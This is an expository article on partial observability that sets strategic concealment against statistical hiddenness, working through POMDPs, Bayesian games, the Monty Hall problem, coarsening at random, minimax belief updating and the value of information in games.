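# Strategic concealment and statistical hiddenness: information hidden by an opponent and information hidden by chance

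## Hidden states, observations and the two ways information goes missing

An agent faces partial observability when it has to act without seeing every fact that bears on its decision. A ship's lookout in fog misses things because water droplets scatter light, while a poker player misses things partly because an opponent bets in a way meant to hide the strength of a hand. Statisticians and control engineers have mostly studied the first situation and game theorists the second, often with the same mathematics under different names. The important difference is whether the process between the facts and the observer reacts to what the observer does. A poker opponent adjusts to the player's choices, but fog scatters light the same way however the lookout responds to a sighting.

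### One agent and a sensor

The facts that matter to a decision and that the agent cannot see directly make up the hidden state, s. What the agent does see is an observation, o. An observation function O(o | s) gives the probability of each observation in each state. For a sensor, this is the kind of figure that a manufacturer can measure on a test bench and print in the manual. The agent begins with prior probabilities P(s), and after seeing o it replaces them with a belief b(s) by Bayes' rule:

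b(s) = O(o | s) P(s) / Σ O(o | s′) P(s′)

The sum over all possible states s′ is the total probability of seeing o, and dividing by it makes the beliefs add up to 1.

A guard watches a warehouse where an intruder comes on one night in five. A sensor sounds an alarm on 80% of the nights with an intruder and on 10% of the nights without one. Over 100 nights, there are on average 20 with an intruder, and the sensor detects 16 of them. It also sounds 8 false alarms on the other 80 nights. Since 16 of the 24 alarms are real, the guard should put the probability of an intruder after an alarm at 16/24, or two thirds. The sensor misses 4 intruders over the 76 silent nights, so the probability after a silent night is 4/76, or about 5%.

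When the state changes over time and the agent acts repeatedly, the agent uses its previous belief and a rule for how the state changes to make each update. This model is called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, and Karl Johan Åström described it in 1965. The current belief contains everything in the agent's history that is relevant to choosing well, so the agent can forget the rest.

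A noisy sensor sometimes gives the wrong reading, while one with limited range or resolution gives the same reading in different states. *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty* (2021) describes both cases with a single observation function. The function can represent noise when there are as many observations as states, and when there are fewer, it represents states that the agent cannot tell apart.

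### A second agent

The model for several agents is the partially observable stochastic game, also called a partially observable Markov game. *Bridging the Gap between Partially Observable Stochastic Games and Sparse POMDP Methods* (Becker and Sunberg, 2024) defines it by a set of players, a set of states, and each player's actions, observations, rewards and observation function. All the players' actions can affect how the state changes and what each player observes. With only one player, the game is a POMDP.

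An information set is a group of positions that a player cannot tell apart on their turn. The guard who hears an alarm may be facing an intruder or an empty yard, and both possibilities belong to the same information set. For players who forget nothing, *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) matches each information set to a history of the player's own actions and observations. A POMDP planner uses the same kind of history.

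A player's type is the private information it starts the game with, such as its goal or abilities. In the late 1960s John Harsanyi proposed treating types as if chance had drawn them from a known distribution before play began. A player can then treat its uncertainty about an opponent as uncertainty about a random draw, and reason about it using Bayes' rule.

A strategy, which reinforcement learning researchers call a policy, gives a player's action for everything the player might have observed. The action may be random, as when a poker player bluffs with a certain probability.

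A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. The definition does not cover how players reach an equilibrium, and a game can have several.

A perfect Bayesian equilibrium specifies the players' beliefs as well as their strategies. Each player must act optimally given its beliefs at every information set, and the beliefs must follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever the strategies give an observation positive probability. For an observation with zero probability, Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero, so it leaves the beliefs open. For example, if no type of visitor brings a gift in equilibrium, Bayes' rule does not determine what to believe about the type of a visitor who brings one.

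### Where the update breaks

Suppose now that the intruder can choose a route. The front path crosses the sensor's field. A gap in the back hedge lies outside it, so an intruder who comes that way sets off no more alarms than an empty yard does, 10%. If the intruder takes the hedge with probability q, the chance of an alarm on a night with an intruder is

0.8(1 − q) + 0.1q = 0.8 − 0.7q

After an alarm, the guard's belief is two thirds if q = 0, as before, 53% if q = ½, and 20% if q = 1. The guard started at 20%, so the alarm provides no evidence when q = 1. The sensor hasn't changed, and the manual is still right about the front path, but the guard needs an average over routes, weighted by how likely the intruder's strategy makes each one. In general, if π(a | s) is the probability that the other agent takes action a in state s, the correct observation function for Bayes' rule is Σ π(a |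 s) O(o | s, a), summed over a.

Becker and Sunberg conclude more generally that a player in such a game cannot compute its belief about the state without first knowing the other players' policies. Without that knowledge, it can only give a range for the probability of a state. In Becker and Sunberg's construction, this range runs from the lowest to the highest value the probability takes across the histories in the information set. For the guard who hears an alarm and knows nothing of the intruder's habits, the range is 20% to 67%.

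This dependence is clearest when the observer has no sensor and sees only the other player's moves. In *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2025), the informed player knows the state, the observer does not, and both see every move. The observer updates their belief by multiplying the prior probability of each state by the probability that the informed player's strategy would produce the observed moves in that state. The informed player's strategy thus entirely replaces the sensor's specification in Bayes' rule. Once that strategy is given, the formula does not involve the observer's own strategy, but the informed player takes the observer's conduct into account when choosing which strategy to use.

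Suppose that in the warehouse example an undisturbed raid is worth 10 to the intruder and a raid that ends in capture is worth 0. Using the hedge is slow and reduces the intruder's payoff by 3.5. A search reduces the guard's payoff by 1 but always finds an intruder who is there, which is worth 2, so searching is worthwhile when the chance of an intruder exceeds one half. A guard who trusts the manual puts that chance at two thirds after every alarm and always searches. The intruder expects this and always uses the hedge. Only one alarm in five is then real, and the guard loses 0.6 per search on average. Giving up searching doesn't help for long, because the intruder goes back to the front path and the alarms become reliable again.

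Neither of these is an equilibrium. In the only equilibrium, both players randomise. The guard searches after half of the alarms, which makes the two routes equally good for the intruder (each is worth 6). The intruder takes the hedge four times in seven, which brings the guard's belief after an alarm to one half and leaves the guard indifferent about searching. The sensor now detects 40% of intruders. No bench test would have produced that number, because it is the rate at which searching after an alarm just breaks even. It depends on what a search costs, what a catch is worth, how often intruders come and how often the sensor raises false alarms.

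A POMDP always has at least one optimal policy without randomness, as Becker and Sunberg point out, so a single-agent method that treats the game as a POMDP cannot find an equilibrium that exists only in random strategies. Their method avoids the circular dependence between probabilities and strategies by keeping the positions in an information set together and adjusting all the players' strategies without fixing the positions' probabilities in advance. It finds equilibria in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss.

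Some work reasonably assumes this difficulty away to keep the problem tractable. Sang and Maheshwari (2026), in *Nash Approximation Gap in Truncated Infinite-horizon Partially Observable Markov Games*, assume strategy independence of beliefs, which requires that any two sets of strategies that could have produced the same public information lead to the same belief about the state and the players' private information. With this condition and another on how information accumulates, one fixed update rule works for every strategy, much as in a POMDP. The warehouse example violates strategy independence because the same alarm leads to a belief of 67% under one intruder strategy and 20% under another.

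*Game Theory and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (De La Fuente, Noguer i Alonso and Casadellà, 2024) defines an agent's belief as the probability of the state given its own past observations and actions. The belief also depends on the other agents' policies, but the formula has no symbol for them. This omission is harmless as long as those policies don't change. However, the same overview describes learning among several agents as a moving target, because each agent's environment shifts whenever another changes its policy. A belief computed from the old policies is then wrong.

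### A test for the two kinds of hiding

The hiding process is the rule that determines what an observer sees in each state. The warehouse example suggests sorting hiding processes by whether they would change if the observer changed its decision rule. If the process would not change, as with noise and limited range or resolution, the missing information is a case of statistical hiddenness. If the process would change because another agent chooses what to hide based on how the observer will respond, the missing information is a case of strategic concealment.

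Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, made nearly the same distinction in the 1950s. In *Progress and Entropy*, a chapter of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he asked whether the scientist's enemy, disorder, is a Manichaean devil or an Augustinian one. The Manichaean devil is an opponent who keeps his policy secret and changes it once anyone begins to discover it. The Augustinian devil is only the measure of human weakness, and although it may be hard to uncover, once found it stays uncovered. Wiener thought that a physicist can therefore be judged by his best moments, since nature will not exploit his bad ones, while a chess player can lose because of his worst.

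Wiener's devil reveals himself by changing his behavior. The test above concerns what would happen, which may never be observed, because an opponent who has correctly foreseen the observer's rule may never need to change. In the warehouse equilibrium, for example, the alarm rate is steady from month to month, and the alarm record alone would look like that of a mediocre sensor.

Under this test, turning a camera from the gate to the yard changes what the guard sees, but it does not change the hiding process if the camera's performance in each position stays the same. Purpose alone does not make concealment strategic either. For the guard, an intruder who always goes by the hedge out of habit is like any other blind spot. Similarly, Garrido-Merchán writes that in learning, it is correct to treat other agents as part of the environment when their strategies are frozen, but not when everyone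 is adapting. Timing also matters, because an intruder who hears of the guard's new routine only after a month is a fixed hazard until then.

Both kinds of hiding can occur in one problem. *Strategic Concealment of Environment Representations in Competitive Games* (Guan, Maity and Tsiotras, 2025) analyses a game in which an attacker crosses a grid towards a goal using a private map that lumps neighbouring cells together. Such maps arise without anyone intending to hide anything, because sensors have finite range and resolution and computing is limited. The lumping puts the attacker at a disadvantage because it has to follow the same rule of movement throughout each lump. A defender watches every step for a while and then places a barrier. In the paper's example, the barrier that hampers an attacker whose map is coarse near the goal leaves an attacker with a fine map there a manageable way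 round, so the attacker has a reason to hide which map it has. In simulations, the attacker randomised its path, which led the defender to choose barriers poorly, and did better than by taking the best direct path and revealing its map. The attacker conceals its map only where this helps it, rather than trying to make the defender as uncertain as possible.

An observer can also choose to go without information because of an opponent. According to *Strategic Communication under Threat* (2025), researchers on pursuit and evasion have long modelled visibility limits set by the environment and the costs of using a sensor. They have studied exposure much less, where looking for the opponent reveals the observer's own position. For example, a pursuer may keep its radar off, and miss what the radar could have detected, because the opponent could use the signal to locate it.

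### Concealment and deception

Deception can be defined as concealment that works by giving the observer a false belief, not merely by leaving the observer uncertain. By this definition, an intruder who slips through a hedge conceals their presence without deceiving the guard, who is left unsure. An intruder concealed by a courier's uniform deceives the guard if the guard becomes confident that the intruder is a courier.

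Writers disagree about whether deception should be defined this narrowly. James Edwin Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the traditional definition, on which to deceive is to intentionally cause a belief that one knows or believes to be false. This doesn't require a false statement. In one of Kant's examples, someone packs a bag as though for a holiday in order to catch a thief. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan proposed a wider definition that also covers making someone lose a true belief or preventing them from gaining one. The objection is that this only keeps a person ignorant, and not knowing the capital of Estonia is different from thinking it is Riga. Carson's *Lying, deception, and related concepts* also distinguishes deception from withholding information.

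Computer security has tended to use "deception" in the wider sense, which includes hiding information as well as creating false beliefs. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy*, count both as deception and distinguish them with two terms from biology. Crypsis hides what is there, as when a defender keeps an attacker from learning that a database exists. Mimesis creates a specific false belief, as when an attacker thinks there is a database and there is none. The narrow sense of deception covers only mimesis. Its advantage is that it separates two problems that need different remedies. A deceived observer, unlike an uncertain one, doesn't know that it needs more evidence.

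In a model where beliefs are probabilities, the border is a matter of degree. A guard who knows the equilibrium strategies puts the chance of an intruder at one in seven after a silent night, and over many silent nights an intruder is present one time in seven. Nobody can mislead such an observer on average, but on a particular night the observer may still be confident and wrong. Pawlick and colleagues note that in some perfect Bayesian equilibria the sender of a message can induce a specific false belief in its receiver.

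### Counting the loss in bits

Information theory measures how much information an observer lacks, whether an opponent or chance hid it. The entropy of a belief is −Σ b(s) log₂ b(s), in bits, and is largest when all states are equally likely. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and the guard's prior of one in five has an entropy of 0.72 bits.

Mutual information is the average number of bits by which seeing one variable reduces the entropy of another. When every intruder takes the front path, the alarm carries 0.28 bits about whether an intruder is there. A single observation can still make the observer less certain. If the alarm sounds, the guard's entropy rises from 0.72 to 0.92 bits, while silence, which is more common, lowers it to 0.30. When the intruder mixes between the path and the hedge as in the equilibrium, the same alarm carries 0.065 bits, less than a quarter as much.

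## Updating a belief when someone chose what you would see

In the warehouse, the guard's belief after an alarm depended on the intruder's choice of route as well as on the sensor. A similar problem arises, without noise or lies, when someone who knows the facts chooses which true fact to reveal. The best-known example is the Monty Hall problem, which the biostatistician Steve Selvin posed in 1975 and Marilyn vos Savant made famous in her magazine column in 1990. A game show has three doors, with a car behind one and goats behind the other two. The player picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to show a goat and offers to let the player switch to door 2.

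Most people answer that switching makes no difference. They reason that door 3 is ruled out and the other two doors were equally likely before, so each now has probability 1/2. This is naive conditioning, which means updating on the content of an observation (the car is not behind door 3) while ignoring how the observation was selected. Whether the answer is right depends on how the host chose which door to open.

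### One open door, several hosts

*Monty Hall, Monty Fall, Monty Crawl* (Rosenthal, 2008) solves all the versions with one rule, which is Bayes' rule with equal priors. If several possibilities were equally likely at first, the updated probability of each is proportional to how likely the observer was to see what they saw if that possibility were true.

The standard host always opens a door that the player didn't pick, always shows a goat and always offers the switch. If both other doors have goats, he chooses between them with a fair coin. Suppose the player picks door 1. The host then opens door 3 half the time when the car is behind door 1, every time when it is behind door 2, and never when it is behind door 3. The proportions are ½ : 1 : 0, so if he opens door 3, the car is behind door 2 with probability 2/3 and the player should switch.

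In another version, the host slips and knocks open one of the other two doors at random, by chance revealing a goat. Over 300 games in which the player picks door 1, this host opens door 3 in 150. The car is behind door 1 in 50 of those games, behind door 2 in 50, and behind door 3 in 50. If door 3 reveals a goat, the car is therefore equally likely to be behind either closed door. The standard host also opens door 3 in 150 games out of 300, but the car is behind door 2 in 100 of them, because he never opens door 2 when the car is there.

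A third host offers a switch only to players who have already picked the car, so switching always loses. Fallis and Lewis point out in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* that vos Savant's wording doesn't rule this host out, since she never says that the host had to make the offer.

For each position of the car, the table gives the probability that each host opens door 3, shows a goat and offers a switch. The host in the last row follows the standard rules but opens door 3 with probability b when he has a choice.

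| Host | Car behind 1 | Car behind 2 | Car behind 3 | Switching wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | ½ | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Opens a door at random | ½ | ½ | 0 | 1/2 |
| Offers only if the player has the car | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Standard, with a preference | b | 1 | 0 | 1/(1 + b) |

The last entry comes from Bayes' rule with a prior of 1/3 for each door:

P(car behind 2 | host opens 3) = (⅓ × 1) / (⅓ × b + ⅓ × 1) = 1/(1 + b)

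When the host opens door 3, switching wins with the standard probability of 2/3 if b = ½. If b = 0, the host opens door 3 only when he has to, so the car is certainly behind door 2. If b = 1, switching wins with probability 1/2. When the host opens door 2 instead, switching wins with probability 1/(2 − b), by the same calculation.

A player who always switches wins two thirds of the games whatever b is. The host opens door 3 in a fraction (1 + b)/3 of the games and door 2 in a fraction (2 − b)/3. Multiplying each fraction by the chance that switching wins when the host opens that door gives 1/3 both times, for a total of 2/3. If the host prefers one door, one observation becomes more informative and the other less so, but the average chance of winning stays the same.

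When a host with a preference opens door 3, the chance that the car is behind door 1, the player's door, is b/(1 + b), which equals 1/3 only for the fair coin. Many popular explanations of the 2/3 answer rely on the faulty argument that this chance always stays at 1/3 because the host was always going to reveal a goat somewhere else. Fallis and Lewis list more than twenty published explanations that they consider faulty in this or a similar way. They recommend asking how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis, which takes little longer and works for every host.

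Gill (2010), in *The Monty Hall Problem is not a Probability Puzzle*, objects to the fair coin as well. The coin toss is not part of vos Savant's question, and Gill thinks textbook writers assume it because they need it to compute a conditional probability. A player deciding whether to switch hardly needs to know b, since 1/(1 + b) is never below 1/2. Gill prefers to treat the problem as a zero-sum game in which the host also decides where to put the car. A player who picks the first door at random and then switches wins with probability 2/3 wherever the car is and however the host chooses among goats. No player can do better than 2/3 against a host who hides the car at random and tosses a fair coin, so 2/3 is the value of the game.

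This guarantee doesn't depend on the host's habits, but it does assume that the rules require him to open a door and offer the switch every time. If he may decline, the value of the game falls from 2/3 to 1/3. A player who picks at random and never switches still wins 1/3 of the time, and no player can do better against a host who hides the car at random and never opens a door.

### Coarsening at random

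In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern trace the naive answer to the observer's list of possibilities. The player who says 1/2 lists the three possible positions of the car and crosses one out. Grünwald and Halpern call this three-entry list the naive space. The sophisticated space lists every combination of state and observation, such as "car behind door 1, host opens door 3". Conditioning on this longer list gives the right answer, but the observer needs to know the hiding process to assign probabilities to its entries.

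An older puzzle shows the fault in naive conditioning more clearly. Two of the three prisoners a, b and c will be executed, and a asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die. Naive conditioning lowers a's own chance of execution from 2/3 to 1/2 whether the jailer names b or c, so a could have felt safer without asking. This can't be correct, because the average of the updated probabilities, weighted by how likely each answer is, must equal the prior.

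In 1991 the statisticians Daniel Heitjan and Donald Rubin published the exact condition under which naive conditioning is right. They dealt with coarse data, where the observer learns only that the true state lies in some set U. A hiding process satisfies coarsening at random, or CAR, if each observation is equally likely in every state compatible with it. The reason is visible in Bayes' rule:

P(s | U observed) = P(U observed | s) P(s) / Σ P(U observed | s′) P(s′)

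The sum runs over the states in U. P(U observed | s) cancels only if it is the same for all of these states, and the formula then reduces to naive conditioning, P(s)/Σ P(s′).

The standard host violates CAR because he opens door 3 with probability ½ if the prize is behind the door you chose, but with probability 1 if it is behind the other closed door. The host who slips satisfies CAR because he opens door 3 with probability ½ in both cases. People who answer ½ are therefore right when the host slips, but Fallis and Lewis would not give them credit unless they had checked that the evidence favoured neither door.

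In an example from *Robust Probability Updating* (Van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues, 2016), someone throws a fair die out of sight and truthfully reports that the result is in {1, 2, 3, 4}. The only other report available was {3, 4, 5, 6}, and the thrower picks between the two with a fair coin when the result is 3 or 4. In 6,000 throws there are about 1,000 threes, and the thrower reports {1, 2, 3, 4} for about 500 of them. The thrower gives that report about 3,000 times in all, so the probability of a 3 is 500/3,000, or 1/6, rather than the 1/4 you would get by only ruling out 5 and 6. A 1 and a 2 have probability 1/3 each.

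Using a different coin wouldn't make the naive answer correct. CAR requires the report {1, 2, 3, 4} to have the same probability, u, for each of the four throws it includes, and the report {3, 4, 5, 6} to have the same probability, v, for each of its four. A throw of 1 permits only the first report, so u = 1, and a throw of 5 permits only the second, so v = 1. A throw of 3 permits both, and exactly one of them must occur, so u + v = 1, which is impossible if u and v are both 1.

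Grünwald and Halpern turn this into a general method. Each possible observation gives one unknown, and each group of states that no observation separates gives one equation. With n observations there can be as many as 2ⁿ − 1 equations in n unknowns, so often no solution exists unless some states have probability zero. They prove that CAR holds for every hiding process only if the possible observations never overlap. When there are two overlapping observations and both sometimes occur, CAR can hold only if the probability that the truth lies in the overlap is 0 or 1. The die and the standard Monty Hall problem both fail this requirement.

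CAR is a little easier to satisfy with three possible observations. It can hold, for example, if exactly two of the three are true in every state. But if all three possible pairs occur, the person reporting must always choose between the two true observations with exactly equal probability.

These theorems count arrangements of states and observations, so they don't show how often CAR fails in actual data. Grünwald and Halpern acknowledge that the favourable arrangements are common in research on missing data and survival times. They describe a procedure that always satisfies CAR. It picks a sensor without regard to the true state, and that sensor reports which of its non-overlapping groups of states contains the true one. The host who slips fits this description, since each door he might knock open amounts to a sensor for whether the car is behind it.

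A drug trial in which some patients drop out also has a favourable arrangement. Researchers measure the change in blood pressure for those who stay and learn nothing about the rest. CAR requires patients to be equally likely to drop out whatever effect the drug had on them. Grünwald and Halpern mention a real study whose physicians believed that the drug's effect on dropouts was very different from its effect on those who stayed. Researchers can't settle such a question from the observed data alone, because any set of observed frequencies could have come from some process that satisfies CAR.

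### When nobody knows how the message was chosen

An observer who doubts CAR often has no other assumption to use instead. One response is to consider every possible hiding process and report the resulting range of beliefs, as Becker and Sunberg did for a player who doesn't know the other players' strategies. De Cooman and Zaffalon apply this idea to a medical test in *Updating Beliefs with Incomplete Observations*. One patient in a hundred has a disease, and the test detects it without error, but one patient's result is missing. Naive conditioning leaves that patient's probability of disease at 1%. But the patient is certainly ill if only positive results go missing, and certainly healthy if only negative ones do. The probability could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 100%, and de Cooman and Zaffalon conclude that the doctor should find out more about how results get lost before making a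 diagnosis.

Even a wide range of possible probabilities can be enough to make a decision. If the host follows the standard rules but b is unknown, switching wins with probability between 1/2 and 1, so it is never worse than staying.

Van Ommen and colleagues derive a single set of probabilities by imagining a game against an opponent. A quizmaster sees a state drawn at random from known probabilities and picks a true message from a fixed list. The contestant sees only the message and assigns a probability to each state. A loss function scores this prediction against the true state. The game is zero-sum, so the quizmaster tries to maximize the expected loss. The minimax update is the prediction rule that minimizes the contestant's largest possible expected loss.

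A common loss function is logarithmic loss, −log₂ Q(s), where Q(s) is the probability that the contestant gave to the true state. For the die, the minimax update after {1, 2, 3, 4} gives 1/3 each to 1 and 2 and 1/6 each to 3 and 4. After {3, 4, 5, 6}, it gives 1/6 each to 3 and 4 and 1/3 each to 5 and 6. These are the correct probabilities for the fair coin, but here the contestant can use them without knowing whether the quizmaster flips a coin. If the throw is 3 or 4, the loss is log₂ 6 bits after either message, so the quizmaster can't change it by preferring one message. The expected loss is therefore 1.92 bits for every quizmaster. Naive conditioning always gives the true state 1/4, so in this game it always loses 2 bits, which is worse than the minimax update's expected loss even when the quizmaster is friendly.

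In the minimax solution for logarithmic loss, a state has the same probability after every message that covers it, provided the quizmaster uses all the messages. This property makes the quizmaster's choice irrelevant here. Van Ommen and colleagues call the property reverse coarsening at random, or RCAR, and it nearly reverses CAR, under which a message has the same probability in every state it covers. If the messages don't overlap, the quizmaster has no choice to make, and naive conditioning is right even against an opponent.

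The loss function can change the answer. Brier loss, another common loss function, adds up the squared differences between the prediction and a prediction that is certain of the true state. Van Ommen and colleagues split one door of the Monty Hall game in two, so that the four doors have probabilities 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The quizmaster can say either "door 1 or 2" or "door 2, 3 or 4". Under logarithmic loss, door 2 gets probability 1/3 after both messages. Under Brier loss, it gets about 38% after the short message and 28% after the long one. Logarithmic loss depends only on the probability given to the true door, but Brier loss also depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the wrong doors. Brier loss is lower when two wrong doors share the remainder than when one has all of it, so equal probabilities for door 2 would no longer leave the quizmaster indifferent between the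 messages when door 2 is the true door.

For some lists of messages, the quizmaster's best strategy is the same for all regular loss functions, meaning those that treat the states alike and meet a mild continuity condition. This happens when each message leaves only two states possible, or when the messages form a matroid. In a matroid, for any two messages and any state that only the first covers, you can replace that state in the first message with one that only the second covers and get another message on the list. Examples of matroids are lists on which each message rules out a single state, and the list of all sets of a given size. Two-state messages and matroids are the only two cases among lists that have no redundant messages and don't split into separate games. For any other such list, the best strategies under logarithmic and Brier loss differ for some prior probabilities.

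The Monty Hall game belongs to both classes, and the minimax update gives the other unopened door a probability of 2/3 under both logarithmic and Brier loss. The two dice messages belong to neither class. For a fair die, the two losses still give the same update because of symmetry, but for some loaded dice they give different updates, so the minimax belief depends on which loss is used.

Whether the host's preference matters to him also depends on the loss. Every b is equally good for the host if the player only has to name a door, consistent with the constant 2/3 found above. But when the player reports a probability and receives a logarithmic or Brier score, the host's only optimal strategy is to flip a fair coin, because any preference gives the player extra information on average.

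### Senders who aren't trying to confuse anyone

As van Ommen and colleagues concede, few real senders share this quizmaster's aim of being as uninformative as possible. For example, a newspaper may select stories to sell copies, and a company may present its results in the best light. Some messages come from a process with no aims.

They reply that the game is a way to find a prediction whose expected loss stays below a known limit however the messages came about, so it needn't describe the sender. Any other prediction risks a larger loss. They add that the result is compatible with Bayesian reasoning, since it amounts to adopting a particular prior about how the sender picks messages. In simple cases such as Monty Hall, many Bayesians would have chosen the same prior.

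This is a good defence for an observer who knows nothing about the sender, but one who knows something can do better. Suppose the person with the die always says {1, 2, 3, 4} when the result is 3 or 4. A contestant who knew this would lose 1.67 bits on average, because the report {3, 4, 5, 6} would narrow the result to 5 or 6. A contestant using the minimax update would still lose 1.92. Van Ommen and colleagues leave open how much a contestant gives up in general by preparing for an opponent who isn't there.

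When each message leaves two states possible, or the messages form a matroid, the same strategies stay optimal even if the two players use different loss functions, so their interests don't have to be exactly opposed. This covers a quizmaster who measures confusion differently from the contestant, but not the company, which wants investors to believe one thing in particular. An investor who knows that the company wants to look successful can read a vague statement as a bad sign, but a rule designed for any sender doesn't use that knowledge.

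The limit on the loss also depends on having the right list of messages. An observer who prepares for the worst host who must open a door has not prepared for the host who makes an offer only to players with the car, because that host can also open no door. Van Ommen and colleagues prove that a quizmaster never needs a message if a vaguer one on the list covers all the same states. If keeping every door closed is allowed, the worst-case host can therefore do so every time, which is how the value of Gill's game fell to 1/3.

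### A sensor that fails in the heat

Statisticians call a hiding process ignorable when an observer can leave it out of the calculation, as coarsening at random (CAR) allows. Whether a process is ignorable does not settle whether the gaps come from chance or from an opponent. CAR concerns how the probability of an observation varies with the state, whereas the test for strategic concealment is whether the process would change if the observer responded differently. A process can therefore pass both tests, only one, or neither.

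Suppose a storeroom overheats on one day in five, and its wireless thermometer fails to send a reading on 40% of hot days and 5% of cool ones. Over 100 days, about 8 blanks come from the 20 hot days and 4 from the 80 cool days, so after a blank, the probability that the room is hot is 8/12, or two thirds. A manager who treats a blank as no information leaves that probability at 20%. The missing readings aren't ignorable, even though nobody is hiding anything. The failure rates stay the same if the manager begins to inspect the room after every blank, so the manager can measure them once and use them in Bayes' rule from then on. The tired host who always opens the lowest-numbered door he can is a similar case, and so is the drug trial if patients leave because the drug isn't working.

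Whether a gap is ignorable also depends on the question. If the same transmitter reports whether a delivery has arrived, and deliveries are as common on hot days as on other days, the manager learns nothing about deliveries from a blank and can ignore it.

Suppose the thermometer is reliable but a rival can jam it. The rival doesn't know the temperature and jams the signal on days when the manager is away, which are no hotter than other days. A blank is then equally likely in a hot room and a cool one, so leaving the probability of a hot room at 20% is correct. The concealment is still strategic, because the rival would pick other days if the manager's schedule changed. Grünwald and Halpern's procedure with several sensors requires only that the choice of sensor be independent of the state, so an opponent could make the choice and always leave the observer with the least useful sensor. The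 observer would learn less, but naive conditioning would still be correct.

If the rival learns the temperature and wants the stock to spoil, jamming on hot days becomes the better plan, and a blank is again a sign of heat. The manager can't treat the failure rates as fixed this time, because the rival, like the warehouse intruder, would adjust to a new inspection routine.

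## When another agent can alter what you observe

A rival who jams a thermometer deprives the manager of readings, and the damage depends on what those readings were worth. The value of information is the best expected payoff an agent can get with an observation minus the best it can get without it. In the warehouse, a guard without a sensor who searched every night would lose 1 each time and gain 2 on one night in five, for an average of −0.6, so the guard never searches and gets 0. If every intruder takes the front path, an intruder is present at two alarms in three, and a search after an alarm earns an average of 2 × ⅔ − 1 = ⅓. Alarms sound on 24 nights in 100, so the sensor is worth 0.24 × ⅓ = 0.08 a night.

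Free information never has negative value for an agent that faces only chance, because the agent can ignore it and act as before. In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell extended this argument to compare sources of information. Source B is a garbling of source A if someone who doesn't know the state could produce B's readings by adding random noise to A's. Suppose a faulty relay replaces the warehouse sensor's output with a coin flip on a quarter of nights. The guard then hears an alarm on 72.5% of nights with an intruder and 20% of nights without one.

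*Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2020) restates Blackwell's theorem for finite sets of states and readings. By this theorem, one source is at least as good as a second in every decision problem exactly when the second is a garbling of the first. The faulty relay therefore can't help any lone guard. It makes the alarm useless to this one, because an alarm now means an intruder only 48% of the time and searching is no longer worthwhile.

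An intruder can also make the sensor worthless to the guard without tampering with it. In the warehouse equilibrium, the guard only breaks even by searching after an alarm, so the sensor adds nothing to the guard's payoff. It still lowers the intruder's payoff from a raid, from 10 without a sensor, when the guard never searches, to 6 in equilibrium.

### When others know what you know

Information can have negative value when other agents know about it and respond. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with two firms that make the same product. Suppose the price is 12 minus the firms' total output, and production costs nothing. If both firms choose at the same time, each makes 4 units in equilibrium and earns 16. If one firm, the follower, instead sees the other's output before choosing its own, the leader makes 6 units,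 the follower's best reply is 3, and the price falls to 3. The leader then earns 18 and the follower only 9.

Receiving free, accurate and relevant information has lowered the follower's payoff by 7. Ignoring the information doesn't help, since making 4 units anyway would earn 8. A lone decision-maker who ignores a reading gets the old payoff because nothing else has changed, but here the leader has already raised its output, expecting the follower to look. The follower would gain by committing beforehand to make 4 units. But without some way to bind itself, it has no reason to keep that promise once the leader has made 6, and the leader knows this.

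Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel describe a card game that separates the effect of having information from the effect of the other player knowing that you have it. A card is red or black with equal probability. Player 1 guesses the colour aloud, and then player 2 guesses. If the guesses match, each player gets $2. If they differ, whoever is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. When neither has seen the card, player 2 does best by contradicting player 1, and each expects $3. When both have seen it, both name the true colour and each gets $2.

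Suppose instead that only player 1 has seen the card. If player 2 doesn't suspect this, player 2 still contradicts player 1's guess, and player 1 collects $6 every time. If player 2 knows that player 1 has looked, player 2 copies the guess and each gets $2. Looking therefore gains player 1 $3 if player 2 doesn't suspect it and loses player 1 $1 if player 2 knows.

Neyman (1991) argues in *The positive value of information* that examples of harmful information compare two different games. Neyman puts both situations inside one larger game, in which one player's information becomes finer while everyone else's stays the same, and proves that this player can't be worse off in equilibrium. The harm in the examples comes from the other players knowing that the player is informed. A follower can still lose by being able to see the leader's output, because it may have no way to hide this ability.

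In a zero-sum game, extra information can't hurt a player, even if the opponent knows the player has it, because the player can ignore it and still guarantee the old value of the game whatever the opponent does. A follower who sees the leader's output has no such guarantee. The leader could also have produced 6 units in the simultaneous game, but against an output of 4 this would have cut its profit from 16 to 12. Producing 6 raises the leader's profit only when the follower can see it and cut back. In a zero-sum game, a move that hurts one player helps the other, so the opponent never avoids a harmful move for fear of hurting itself.

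More information also cannot hurt players who share all their interests. *Positive value of information in games* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 2003) identifies a class of games in which every player benefits from more information, including games where all players receive the same payoff. Between these extremes, the effect varies. In computer experiments by Bertschinger and colleagues, a follower saw the leader's move through a noisy channel. Slightly better information could help or hurt either player, depending on how noisy the channel was to begin with.

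### A sensor that the defender can manipulate

Even where information can't hurt, an opponent may be able to make it worthless. Hespanha, Ateşkan and Kızılocak (2000), in *Deception in Non-Cooperative Games with Partial Information*, work out when this happens in a small zero-sum game. An attacker must choose one of two equally valuable targets, and a defender divides three units between them. The attacker's loss is 0 if the chosen target has no units, c₁ if it has one, c₂ if two and 1 if all three. The attacker tries to minimize this loss and the defender tries to maximize it. Let c₁ = 0.4 and c₂ = 0.8.

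With no sensor, the attacker can only toss a coin to choose a target. The attacker's expected cost is then (0.4 + 0.8)/2 = 0.6 if the defender splits the units two and one, and 0.5 if all three are together. The defender therefore splits them and chooses at random which target gets two, which holds the attacker's expected cost at 0.6.

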